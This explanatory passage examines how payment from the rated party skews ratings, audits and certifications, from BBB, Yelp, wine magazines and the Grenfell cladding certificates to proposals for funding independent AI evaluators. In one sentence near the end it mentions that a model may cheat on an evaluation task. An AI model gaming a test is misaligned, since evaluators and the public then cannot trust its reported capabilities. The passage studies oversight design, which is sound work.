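ABC7 Chicago's *Why are non-BBB businesses getting bad grades?* compares two florists. One belonged to BBB and had an A-plus with three complaints. Tuckahoe Florist, a non-member, had an F with one unanswered complaint. The reporters found many other businesses with an F and a single unresolved complaint, none of them members. These comparisons don't show that BBB graded the same conduct differently, because the reporters chose the examples and an answered complaint is less serious than an ignored one. But they are consistent with a system in which dues bought a business the opportunity to respond.

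On November 18, 2010, the Better Business Bureau (BBB) agreed to stop giving businesses rating points for paying dues, according to *Attorney General Announces BBB To Stop Awarding Ratings For Cash* (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, 2010). It also promised to make complaints about every business easier to see, whether or not the business paid. In March 2013, it expelled its Southern California chapter, then its largest, according to *Better Business Bureau Gives Boot To Southern California Chapter Over Pay-To-Play System* (Consumerist, 2013).

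Anyone can check that the bonus is gone from the formula, but it is much harder to check that a local bureau tries equally hard to reach members and non-members. Consumerist reported in 2015 that businesses were still claiming it didn't, and that some former members said their grades had plummeted after they stopped paying. These businesses had an obvious interest in blaming BBB. Consumerist was summarizing an investigation by CNNMoney (2015), which judged the grades arbitrary and erratic. CNNMoney also found high grades among non-members that faced government action, so payment can't fully explain the grades.

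BBB now states that dues "do not buy a rating, and they do not remove a complaint". Comparing how quickly local bureaus told members and non-members about similar complaints, and how many businesses in each group replied, would test this better than comparing average grades. BBB invites only businesses with a B or better to become accredited, so members should have higher grades even if it treats everyone alike. Membership can also lower a grade, because BBB routinely checks whether applicants have the professional licenses they need but does not routinely check other businesses, and a missing license lowers the score by 41 points.

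### Yelp's advertisers and its review filter

Yelp publishes customers' reviews of local businesses and sells advertising to the same businesses, which can't opt out of being reviewed. An automated filter hides reviews that it classifies as unreliable. Yelp can also remove reviews that break its rules, so businesses have a reason to report reviews they dislike.

Until April 2010, Yelp openly sold advertisers the ability to choose a favorite review to appear at the top of their page, although this did not change the reviews. Yelp dropped the feature two months after a group of small businesses sued it, and at the same time began letting users see the reviews its filter had hidden, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yelp makes two major changes in the way reviews are posted*.

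In *Levitt v. Yelp! Inc* (2014), decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, businesses accused Yelp of manipulating reviews to make them buy advertising. Boris Levitt, who restored furniture, said that he turned down an offer of advertising when he had 4.5 stars, and that two days later several five-star reviews had vanished and his rating was 3.5. Tracy Chan, a dentist, said she lost nine five-star reviews within days of declining to advertise, then got some of them back within days of signing a contract.

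Cats and Dogs, an animal hospital, made the allegation most relevant to correction. It had asked Yelp to remove a negative review because the visit was too old under Yelp's own rules, and Yelp did so. A salesperson then allegedly offered to hide negative reviews or move them down the page if the hospital advertised. The hospital refused, and a week later the old review was back. If this is true, Yelp made a correction on the merits and then reversed it because the hospital wouldn't pay.

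The court ruled for Yelp without deciding whether any of this had happened, because the case ended before the businesses could collect evidence from Yelp. The judges asked only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to extortion. A threat of economic harm is extortion only if the victim had a prior right to be free of that harm, or if the person making the threat had no right to ask for payment. The businesses had no right to have good reviews appear on Yelp, and the advertising was worth something. If Yelp had moved reviews around to sell advertising, the judges considered that "at most, hard bargaining".

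The businesses also claimed that Yelp had written some of the bad reviews itself. The court found this implausible on the facts alleged, since a competitor or an angry neighbor could just as easily have written the reviews. It also rejected their unfair competition claim because they had not explained how Yelp's conduct harmed competition in general.

The Ninth Circuit said that other legal claims might still cover such conduct. Chan, for example, might have argued that Yelp broke its advertising contract with her. The court also didn't rule on Yelp's defense that federal law protects websites from liability for what their users post. The ruling is therefore not evidence that Yelp treated advertisers and non-advertisers alike. But under the ruling, a review service may be able to sell better treatment without committing extortion, so extortion law gives little protection to a business that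 refuses to pay.

The timing in these stories is suggestive, but such coincidences must be common. Suppose 10,000 businesses turn down a Yelp salesperson in a year, and in any given week the filter hides a noticeable number of good reviews at 3 percent of businesses. About 300 owners would then see their ratings fall within a week of saying no, even if the sales staff had no influence over the filter. The owners who saw nothing unusual would have no reason to sue.

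Research on the filter shows why Yelp so often hides positive reviews. Kamerer (2014), in *Understanding the Yelp review filter*, found that Yelp was much more likely to hide reviews by occasional, isolated users than by prolific and well-connected ones, and that the content of the review made no difference. A satisfied customer who joins Yelp to praise a dentist is the kind of user whose review Yelp is more likely to hide. Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It till you make it*, report that Yelp filtered about 16 percent of restaurant reviews, and that these tended to be more extreme than the rest, whether positive or negative.

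Luca and Zervas also tested whether Yelp's filter treated advertisers' reviews differently, and found no significant difference. This result deserves as much weight as the owners' stories because it covers many restaurants that the researchers did not select for having a grievance. If Yelp had been using the filter to hide advertisers' bad reviews, or to punish other restaurants by hiding their good ones, the filtering patterns of the two groups should have differed. A large, systematic scheme of that kind is therefore unlikely.

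The study of Yelp's automated filter provides less evidence about the allegation by Cats and Dogs, which concerned a review that Yelp had removed on request. Removal requests go to a person, and the study can't show whether advertisers' requests succeed more often. It also can't rule out favors by a few salespeople or, since it looked at restaurants, favors to dentists and vets.

### Trustpilot's free and paying businesses

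Trustpilot, another large review site, offers businesses a free plan and paid subscriptions. In a submission to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, Trustpilot says businesses on the free plan can reply to reviews, report them and invite customers to write them. Trustpilot also shows on each business's page whether the business subscribes. Formally, businesses don't have to subscribe to contest a review, just as issuers don't have to pay Moody's to appeal a rating.

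Inviting reviews can improve a business's rating more than contesting them. If a business with 100 reviews, 20 of them bad, gets five of the bad ones removed, the share of bad reviews falls from 20 percent to about 16. If it instead invites 200 satisfied customers, and all of them leave good reviews, the share falls to under 7 percent. Every review is then genuine, and none has been corrected or removed. Businesses on free plans can send invitations too, so paying gives an advantage only to the extent that a subscription makes it easier to send them or to choose whom to ask.

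In December 2025 Grizzly Research, which profits when the share prices of companies it criticizes fall, accused Trustpilot of treating paying businesses better. In a denial quoted by the marketing firm The Yardstick Agency, Trustpilot said that it holds all businesses to the same moderation principles, that over 97 percent of businesses on the site don't pay, and that 70 percent of the reviews on free profiles have five stars.

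The last figure is good evidence against the claim that Trustpilot fills free profiles with bad reviews to sell subscriptions, but it doesn't show whether paying businesses do even better. The 97 percent figure is irrelevant, because a company can favor 3 percent of its users as easily as 30 percent. It would be more useful to know what share of reported reviews Trustpilot removes for paying and for free businesses, broken down by the reason for the report. As with rating appeals, though, a higher success rate for subscribers might only mean that they are better at choosing which reviews to report.

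### Second tastings at a wine magazine

Wine offers a cleaner comparison because two leading American publications rated many of the same wines, and *Wine Spectator* sold advertising to wineries while *Wine Advocate* did not take advertising. *Does Advertising Bias Product Reviews?* (Reuter 2009) compares their ratings, using *Wine Advocate*'s as a measure of quality. If *Wine Spectator* favors its advertisers, their wines should score higher there than their *Wine Advocate* ratings would predict.

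Wineries that advertised in a wine magazine received higher ratings from it, by a little less than one point on a 100-point scale. This small difference could reflect favoritism, but wineries may also choose to advertise in a magazine whose critics already like their style of wine, in which case the good ratings led to the advertising.

*Wine Spectator* tastes wines blind, so its critics shouldn't know whose wine they are rating. But the magazine can taste a wine again if the first result is disappointing. This is reasonable because a faulty cork can ruin a single bottle. Retasting is also a correction channel in the strict sense, and blind tasting doesn't prevent its selective use, since someone could decide after the scores are in which wineries get a second chance.

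Retasting only the wines that score too low could raise ratings enough to matter, even if the critic tastes blind. Suppose a critic's scores vary around a wine's true quality with a standard deviation of two points. Half the wines will score too low, by 1.6 points on average. If the magazine retastes all of those and prints the second score, it removes that shortfall but keeps the scores that were too high, so the average rating rises by 0.8 points. If the magazine did this only for advertisers' wines, the increase would account for most of a one-point gap between their ratings and those of other wines.

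Reuter therefore tested separately whether the magazine retasted wines selectively in favor of advertisers, and found little evidence that it did. Selective retasting would be the most obvious way for a commercial department to get around blind tasting. The result makes it harder to attribute the difference in ratings to corrections, though a small bias in retasting could be difficult to detect. Among studies that measure the effect of payment, this is the closest to a test of whether paying customers get more corrections.

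### Mutual fund recommendations

Reuter and Zitzewitz had earlier found a clearer effect in the financial press. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006) examined which mutual funds five American publications recommended. In the three personal finance magazines, a fund was more likely to be recommended if its company had advertised there in the past, even after the researchers controlled for the fund's characteristics and the company's total advertising spending. They found no such relationship in the two national newspapers, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*.

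The same fund companies advertised in both kinds of publication, so if they simply advertised the funds that any sensible journalist would recommend, the relationship should have appeared in the newspapers too. The null result for the newspapers also shows that an outlet can accept a company's money without detectably favoring it. A plausible reason is that the newspapers earned a much smaller share of their income from fund advertising, so they had less to lose by disappointing a fund company.

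The researchers also found that the magazines' recommendations brought new money into the funds but did not predict which funds would do well. The funds that the magazines would probably have recommended without advertising bias later had returns similar to those of the funds they did recommend. Readers therefore seem to have lost little from the bias, but fund companies that didn't advertise lost investors to those that did.

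Nobody in this study contested a finding. An editor choosing from many similar funds can mention an advertiser's fund and leave out a rival's without changing any facts or being asked to by the advertiser.

### What the US rule on fake reviews forbids

A US Federal Trade Commission rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, which took effect in October 2024, bans fake reviews and two ways of suppressing real ones.

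First, nobody may use groundless legal threats, physical threats, intimidation or knowingly false public accusations against the reviewer to prevent a review or get it removed. A business can still ask a website to take down a review that breaks the site's rules, and can threaten to sue if it has a real legal case.

The rule also forbids a business that hides reviews on its own website because they are negative from implying that the ones it displays are all or most of those it received. The business may leave out reviews that are, for example, obscene, fake or irrelevant, as long as it applies the same criteria to favorable and unfavorable ones. This is a sensible test for corrections generally, because it allows a company to remove a faulty review but not to look for faults only among the unfavorable ones.

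However, this part of the rule covers reviews of a business's own products or services. It would apply to a shop that hid one-star reviews of its shoes, but it doesn't directly address a review site that hides bad reviews of a dentist who advertises there. Other laws against deceptive practices may cover that case, particularly if the site claims to treat everyone equally. The rule also doesn't require review sites to give non-paying businesses the same chance to contest a review as paying ones.

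## Certifiers and auditors paid by the companies they inspect

Certifiers do their own inspections, whereas review services mostly publish other people's opinions. A certifier examines something, such as a building product or a fishery, and issues a certificate if it meets a written standard. The company that wants the certificate usually chooses the certifier and pays the fee, as bond issuers do with rating agencies. Customers and regulators then rely on the certificate, often without seeing the evidence behind it.

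### Appeals and complaints

The international standard ISO/IEC 17000 distinguishes two ways to contest a certifier's work, appeals and complaints. Electropedia's *appeal* (2013), which reproduces the 2004 definition, defines an appeal as a request by the provider of the thing being assessed that the certifier reconsider a decision about it. Electropedia's *complaint* (2013) defines a complaint as any other expression of dissatisfaction with the certifier's activities, by any person or organization, "where a response is expected".

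The difference matters most when a certifier has been too lenient. A manufacturer whose product fails can appeal for a new decision, but a customer who thinks a product should have failed can only complain. The definition of a complaint implies only that the certifier will reply, so it can leave the certificate in place, though a good complaint may persuade it to reopen the case. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organizations that certify products, requires a procedure for both complaints and appeals. Someone who did not work on the certification must make or approve the decision that resolves them, which gives the complainant a less biased judge.

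Paying for an inspection can itself bring a right of appeal. European Accreditation (2012), an association of the national bodies that oversee certifiers and inspectors, concluded that when the inspector's client is not the provider of the item, the party directly affected by the decision or the party that contracted the inspection may appeal.

Appeals and complaints both come after a decision. By then the client may already have helped to write it.

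### Arconic and the certificate for Grenfell Tower's cladding

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread mainly through the aluminum cladding panels, which had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The manufacturer, Arconic, sold these panels in Britain with a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA). Builders treated BBA certificates as independent assurance. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) reconstructs how Arconic and the BBA produced the certificate for these panels.

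Builders could rivet the panels flat or have them folded into "cassettes" that hang on rails. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested both forms. The riveted panels appeared to meet class B on the European fire scale. The cassettes gave off so much heat that the laboratory stopped the test after 850 seconds, and Arconic never showed the BBA that result.

The certificate then took shape over 14 months:

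- November 2, 2006: Arconic's UK sales representative suggested certifying the material rather than a complete cladding system. The BBA eventually agreed.
- March 23, 2007: In the final contract, "wall cladding system" became "wall cladding panels".
- May 2007: The BBA asked for fire data on the standard panel. Claude Wehrle of Arconic sent only the riveted result.
- October 22, 2007: The BBA sent Wehrle a working draft and invited corrections. Wehrle reviewed the text at least three times and asked for specific wording, which the BBA accepted each time.
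- December 24, 2007: The BBA sent a final draft, according to Rydon Maintenance's *Phase 2 Module 2 Opening Submissions*, from the company that refurbished the tower.
- January 7, 2008: Wehrle circulated a draft to Arconic's UK sales representatives. One proposed more text, and the BBA added that too.
- January 14, 2008: The BBA issued the certificate.

One of Wehrle's requests was to cite a good European result for a fire-retardant version of the panel. The sentence was accurate and named the version, but it reframed the findings in a way a client would want, by putting a safer product's result in the section readers would consult about the standard panel.

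The most misleading phrase in the certificate, that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface", seems to have come from the BBA itself. Class 0 is a British rating for surfaces that do little to spread fire, and only the fire-retardant version of the panels had passed the tests for it. The inquiry held the BBA responsible for proposing the phrase and Arconic responsible for letting it stand. The certificate also covered riveted panels and cassettes without distinguishing between them.

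Arconic therefore did less damage by influencing the wording than by not disclosing the failed test. The BBA's incompetence also explains a good deal. Nobody there had real expertise in how materials react to fire, and the manager of the assessment thought the method of fixing was irrelevant.

Arconic's failure to answer the BBA also kept the certificate from being corrected later. The BBA was supposed to review the certificate every three years. In the review that began in October 2013, the BBA wrote to Arconic at least a dozen times without getting the information it needed. In January 2014 the laboratory reclassified all forms of the standard panel as E, far below B, and Wehrle told Arconic's sales staff to stop using the old rating. But in April Arconic's UK representative sent the unchanged certificate to the contractor installing the cladding at Grenfell Tower. The BBA closed its review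 in January 2015 using public information. At that time it did not suspend certificates when clients failed to answer.

Even after the fire, the BBA relied on Arconic to check its work. On July 21, 2017, it sent the company a revised draft that still gave the standard panel a B. Wehrle commented on the draft but did not correct the mistake. No other check at the BBA caught it, and the BBA published the draft two weeks later.

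The BBA eventually got the evidence from outsiders. In February 2018 a BBC journalist gave it test reports showing the lower ratings. The BBA wanted to hear Arconic's side before acting, and by then the certificate no longer covered the standard panel. The BBA suspended the certificate in November, after an expert's report to the inquiry revealed the failed cassette test from 2004.

### Kingspan and the certificate for K15 insulation

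The record of a client's edits is fuller for the BBA's certificate on K15, a foam insulation board made by Kingspan. K15 made up only about 5 percent of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, and Kingspan didn't know it was there until after the fire. But the company sold K15 widely for high-rise buildings.

Official guidance offered two main ways to insulate the outer wall of a building over 18 meters tall. Builders could use insulation of "limited combustibility", which excluded K15, or a complete wall design that had passed a large-scale fire test. One wall containing K15 had passed in 2005, but it had outer boards that nobody would use on a real building. Kingspan then changed the foam, and four walls containing the new version failed in 2007 and 2008. Kingspan did not tell the BBA about these failures or that the 2005 test had used the old foam.

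The BBA's first draft, dated June 4, 2008, described K15 as combustible and referred to its use in buildings with no story above 18 meters. A Kingspan employee warned colleagues that publishing this would be a "disaster". The company then proposed a series of changes.

| Kingspan's proposal in 2008 | What appeared in the certificate |
|---|---|
| Remove the restriction to buildings under 18 meters | Advice to consult Kingspan about taller buildings |
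| State that K15 was rated Class 0, using text from a Kingspan brochure | The claim, though the BBA had no test data to support it |
| Describe the wall behind the insulation in the 2005 test as a "non-combustible substrate" instead of "blockwork" | Kingspan's description |
| State that "the product" met the criteria for the large-scale fire test | Kingspan's wording, copied exactly |

Two of these changes made the certificate false. K15 had no valid Class 0 rating, and only a complete wall can meet the criteria for the large-scale test.

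The change from "blockwork" is subtler, because blockwork is non-combustible. The new phrase hid that the test did not cover buildings with steel frames, for which Kingspan had no successful result. Philip Heath, the technical manager who suggested it, wrote that it "might allow us a little spin in the future".

The certificate's advice to consult Kingspan also benefited the company. Gareth Mills, the Kingspan adviser who handled the drafts, told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that he could not remember how the advice got into the certificate. When customers asked about tall buildings, Kingspan almost always told them that K15 was suitable and pointed them to the certificate, which referred them back to Kingspan.

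Within two months of the certificate's publication, the BBA had received several comments from outside the company about the clarity of the fire section. It proposed stating on the front page that the test covered one specific construction on masonry walls. Heath replied in March 2009 that he was concerned about the cost of changing the certificate so soon. Two minutes later he forwarded the exchange to colleagues with the message "Let the file gather dust, guys".

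Kingspan asked the BBA in June 2010 to drop the new wording, then stopped answering. The amended certificate probably came out in July 2013. The BBA had published Kingspan's claim about the fire test 24 days after the company proposed it, while the correction prompted by outsiders took about four and a half years.

The inquiry found "deeply entrenched and persistent dishonesty" at Kingspan. It also concluded that the BBA had compromised its independence by negotiating the wording of its certificates, and had failed to demand evidence for Kingspan's claims. It criticized Local Authority Building Control (LABC), an association of public building inspectors, on the same grounds. In 2009, LABC had certified that K15 could be considered a material of limited combustibility, without receiving any fire test data. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’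 by inquiry report* reports the inquiry's finding that manufacturers' dishonesty was a very significant reason the tower had combustible cladding.

The fees' contribution is harder to determine. Building's *Arconic ‘threatened’ to cut ties with testing house unless its Grenfell cladding* reports evidence, presented at a hearing, that Arconic had threatened to leave the BBA unless it approved the panels. The inquiry's plainest statement about money was its finding that the Building Research Establishment (BRE), which ran the large-scale fire tests, had sacrificed rigor and independence "in favour of financial sustainability". In May 2014, for example, the insulation maker Celotex passed a test after placing fire-resistant boards near the temperature sensors. The inquiry concluded that the BRE employee in charge knew about the boards, which the drawings did not show.

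But BRE also resisted pressure from a paying client that year. When a wall containing K15 failed in March, Kingspan made a formal complaint and warned that it was consulting lawyers. BRE checked a video of the test and stood by its decision. A client may find it easier to influence the design of a test or the description of a result than to overturn a failure recorded on video.

### What outsiders can contest in fisheries

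The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), a nonprofit with a standard and label for sustainable seafood, gives outsiders much stronger rights than ISO's definition of a complaint does. Fisheries that want the label hire an independent certifier, which publishes draft reports before making a final decision.

According to the Marine Stewardship Council's *The MSC objections process*, a fishery can object to the result of its assessment. So can anyone who commented in writing on the first published draft, attended a meeting with the certifier, or was unable to take part because of the certifier's mistakes. They have 15 working days after the final draft appears. Each point must concern how the certifier carried out or scored the assessment and be serious enough to affect the outcome or its conditions. It must usually rest on information the certifier received during the assessment, so new evidence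 of overfishing may come too late.

SeafoodSource's *MSC reduces cost cap on objections* reports that the MSC cut the maximum charge for an objection from £15,000 to £5,000. The MSC still charges a fee once it accepts an objection for appraisal, and waives it only in exceptional circumstances. A fishing company can treat the fee as a business expense, but a small conservation group may have to choose which doubtful certificates to challenge.

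During the MSC's first 15 years, certifiers approved more than 170 fisheries. Conservation groups and others filed 19 formal objections, and only one kept a fishery from getting its certificate. Objectors presumably challenged the certifications they thought weakest, so a success rate of about 5 percent seems low. The certifiers may usually have been right, or the grounds for objecting may have been too narrow. The Marine Stewardship Council's *Independent Adjudicator remands Russia Sea of Okhotsk pollock fishery determination* explains that the adjudicator looked for errors that would materially affect the outcome and did not reassess the fishery.

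Counting only blocked certificates also understates what objectors achieved. In the Sea of Okhotsk case, the environmental group WWF withdrew its objection after the fishery changed its plans for collecting data. The certifier was allowed to go ahead despite a second objection, from a group representing American pollock vessels, but Marine Stewardship Council's *Independent Adjudicator issues final decision in Russia Sea of Okhotsk pollock fishery* credits that objection with improving the scientific basis for the decision. In another case, Megafishnet's *Ross Sea toothfish objection* reports that the certifier had to reconsider its scores and the comments from outsiders.

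Both conservationists and competitors use the procedure. Towers reports that Day Boat Seafoods objected to the certification of a swordfish fishery, partly because of inconsistencies between assessments of the same fish stock. A rival may have mixed motives for objecting, as in MLPerf.

Adjudicators dismiss other objections entirely. One dismissed a challenge by the campaign group Open Seas to scallop dredging in Shetland, according to Saving Seafood (2018). When an adjudicator dismissed an objection to Alaskan salmon in 2013, the objectors had five working days to submit a new or amended notice. Ramsingh (2013) reports that the MSC did not have to disclose the details of dismissed objections, so the public might not be able to judge whether the adjudicator was right.

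In February 2025 the MSC began piloting a new objection procedure, to be reviewed after 12 months. Assurance Services International, which oversees the certifiers, now appraises each objection and can investigate it or refer it to an adjudicator. When it investigates, it publishes any failures it finds, and the certifier must respond and correct its report where necessary before deciding on the certificate. The early success rate is a poor guide to an outsider's chances under the new system. The public now gets a better record of the certifier's mistakes, but the certifier still makes the decision in cases that don't go to an adjudicator.

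### Who pays factory auditors

Big brands often require their suppliers to follow a code of conduct on matters such as working hours and safety, and send auditors to check. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit and sometimes the supplier does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) compared nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid.

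One would expect this if auditors go easier on their customers, and the large number of audits makes a coincidence unlikely. But who paid for each audit was not randomly assigned. A supplier that pays for its own audit may have better working conditions, or may have had more time to prepare. The study counts the violations that auditors reported, which may differ from the number that existed.

Payment was also only one of several influences. Audit teams reported fewer violations if they were all male, had less experience or training, or had visited the same supplier before. Auditors who know a supplier could be lenient even when the brand pays, and inexperienced auditors may miss problems, as the BBA's staff did.

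### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules required the industrial plants in the experiment to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The experiment avoided both problems with the factory study because the researchers decided at random which plants would stop choosing and paying their own auditors, and they measured the pollution themselves.

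The two-year experiment covered 473 plants in the areas around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed in the usual system. For the others, the researchers changed several things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
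- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing numbers that would pass, because careless measurement would have scattered the errors more widely.

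Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, presumably because managers could no longer count on a clean report.

This is the strongest evidence that certifiers and auditors become more accurate when the companies they inspect lose control over them. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. Auditors may have become honest because the plant no longer paid them, because it could no longer replace them, or because someone might repeat their measurements the next week. The fixed fee may also have let them do work they had previously skipped to save money.

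The experiment also can't show how often plants asked for a reading to be changed, because it compares finished reports with actual pollution. To separate the explanations, researchers would need at least two more groups of plants: one that chooses and pays its own auditors but faces back-checks, and one that pays auditors assigned by the regulator.

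## Rules that separate payment from the power to change findings

Nobody has as much authority over AI developers as the Gujarat researchers had over the plants' audits, so reformers have proposed separate rules for contracts, corrections, funding and access. Most would take away only one or two of a developer's powers over a finding.

### Limits in the contract

The easiest change is to limit what developers can do when they review a draft. The developer could point out only confidential information and factual errors, within a fixed number of days, and the evaluator would mark each redaction in the published text. This would end the developer's veto and its power to delay publication, and the evaluator could refuse requests to soften the tone. The developer would still see the findings early and could still redact.

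METR's autumn 2026 terms with Anthropic came fairly close to this, but the contract terms that OpenAI has published include a veto.

Someone still has to decide what is confidential and what is a fact. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending disputes over redactions to arbitration. It also proposes including the company's objections in the audit record where appropriate, so readers can see how the auditors answered them. Arbitration would have mattered most in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, where Anthropic decided what counted as sensitive. No AI developer appears to have accepted an arbitrator.

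Even a heavily redacted report can show readers what kind of evidence is missing. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators explain why they built a test, which risks it covers and which contexts its results apply to. A developer could seldom claim any of this as a trade secret.

Limits on a developer's review of the report also offer little protection if the developer controls the material the report is based on. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment. An evaluator that has to leave its notes on the company's computers may find it hard to defend a disputed sentence later.

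### Sponsor review in drug trials

Medical researchers have argued over the same clauses for decades, because drug companies pay universities and hospitals to test their products. In 1995 the drug company Boots used an approval clause to stop researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, from publishing a study of its thyroid drug Synthroid. The study, which found that cheaper versions were equivalent to the original, was not published until 1997.

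*Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche et al., 2006) examined the protocols, or written plans, of 44 trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty of the protocols limited publication. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published papers mentioned these limits.

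Kasenda and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, examined 647 protocols from Switzerland, Germany and Canada, approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 that described a publication agreement, 393 gave the company a right to disapprove manuscripts or at least to review them. That figure combines vetoes with rights only to comment, so the share of companies with a veto was probably much lower. Both studies count the rights companies had, not how often they used them.

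American medical schools reported stricter standards. *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (Mello, Clarridge and Studdert, 2005) surveyed administrators at 107 of them. More than 85 percent said their office would refuse a clause that let the sponsor revise the manuscript or decide whether to publish it. But half would let the sponsor write the draft, and 24 percent would let it insert its own statistical analyses. Administrators have some reason to describe their standards as stricter than they are. Even if their answers were accurate, most schools denied sponsors a veto but many still let them influence how the findings were presented.

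The medical schools could refuse to give drug companies a veto because the companies needed the schools' doctors and patients, and most other schools would refuse too. AI evaluators have much less bargaining power, because a developer can test its own model and can choose among evaluators who all want access.

From 2005, leading medical journals also refused to publish new trials unless researchers had registered them publicly before enrolling patients, so a trial left a public record even if its results never appeared. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors write down their questions, metrics and criteria for success before they see results. If evaluators also published this record, a developer couldn't suppress the evaluation unnoticed. The journals could enforce their rule because companies wanted to publish in them. AI developers publish their own system cards, so the pressure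 to make these records public would have to come from customers, insurers or the law.

### Corrections that everyone can see

Limits on review hardly change how many harmful errors a developer gets fixed, because the developer can still report every one it finds. In the formula from the beginning, the developer's average advantage is *e*(*p* − *q*)/2, where *p* is the share of harmful errors that get fixed and *q* is the share of flattering errors that do. Visible correction reduces this advantage by raising *q*, because it helps people who have a reason to look for flattering errors.

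Suppose again that errors are 4 points and the developer gets 90 percent of the harmful ones fixed. If critics get half of the flattering errors fixed instead of none, the developer's average advantage falls from 1.8 points to 0.8. The average squared error also falls, from 8.8 to 4.8, so individual reports become more accurate.

Critics alone still don't close the 1.4-point gap with an equally good rival that gets only 20 percent of the errors against it fixed. If the rival had the same chance to reply and got 70 percent fixed, the gap would shrink to 0.4 points.

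A useful public log would give the date of each change, the old and new text or score, the reason, and who asked for it. Epoch and Arena publish changelogs but usually leave out who asked. Anyone could use that detail to count how many accepted corrections favored the company that paid. But a log can't record a sentence that an evaluator decided not to write, and METR's account suggests that such decisions matter.

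Publishing both versions, as METR did with its May 2026 review of Anthropic, puts little burden on the evaluator. But because the original criticism stays public, the company gains less from fixing the fault and may fight harder over the first draft.

Giving everyone the same time to reply is harder, because evaluators can't share an unreleased model's secrets with the developer's rivals. But they could do the confidentiality check privately and then publish a provisional report, which the developer, its rivals and its critics would all have, say, three weeks to challenge. A false finding could damage a company before the three weeks were up. An evaluator could reduce this risk by letting the developer report plain errors earlier, as long as the evaluator recorded every resulting change in the log.

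Competitors already review each other's results in MLPerf, and outsiders can object to draft fishery certificates, but no evaluator of AI safety appears to give critics the same review period as the developer. Critics would also need at least a sample of the model's answers, because they couldn't tell from a final score alone whether the model had solved a task or cheated.

### Who pays and who chooses

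If someone other than the developer pays the evaluator, the developer can no longer reward a friendly evaluator with another contract. The change may also make the evaluator less dependent on the developer for access, depending mostly on whether the developer can refuse the evaluator.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Effect on access dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays directly | The developer | None. The evaluator needs the developer for fees and models |
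| Developers pay into a pool | The fund | Small, unless members must admit whomever the fund sends |
| Developer pays, a third party assigns | The third party | Large if the developer can't refuse the evaluator, small if it can |
| Donors pay | Evaluator and developer agree | None |
| Government pays | A public agency | Large only if the agency can compel access |

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for a pooled fund. Leading developers would each contribute about 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by the paper's estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would switch to assessing another company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference. Companies that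 retaliated would face sanctions.

The amounts look realistic, since donors recently promised METR alone more than the largest of these contributions. The incentives are less certain. If developers can stop contributing, the fund has to satisfy them as a group, and they may share an interest in lenient tests. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. A compulsory levy would protect the fund better, because a company couldn't retaliate by stopping its payments.

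Insurers could also pay. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers want accurate estimates of risk, since a reassuring report that turns out to be wrong costs them money. But an insurer might not mind a report that exaggerated the risk and justified a higher premium. The proposal recommends no particular model because the evidence is thin, but it calls for progress toward alternatives by the end of 2026. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Miles Brundage was still mentioning pooled funding and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select" as possibilities in late August.

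Under such a rule, someone other than the developer would assign the evaluator. The Gujarat experiment gives some support to this idea, although it combined assignment with other changes. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Assignment works less well in a small field, because the next evaluator on the list may know little about biology or hacking. Developers would also want to reject evaluators they considered a security risk. If they could do so without giving reasons, they would largely regain the power to choose their evaluator.

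Government testing removes the commercial tie. Thurnherr and colleagues explain that public bodies are independent of AI companies and can use classified information, but that doing all the work themselves is expensive and doesn't help other evaluators develop. Grants to outside groups would help those groups develop, but with less control over quality. The US standards agency NIST has started a program that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But governments have their own interests, especially when they test another country's models.

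Donors may have interests too. Bak-Coleman (2026) complains in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum share funders, board members and former employers with the industry they test. A donor who owns part of an AI company could bring back the conflict of interest that refusing fees was meant to remove. This is a good reason to disclose donors' holdings, though it doesn't show that any donor has influenced a finding.

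### Standards for evaluators

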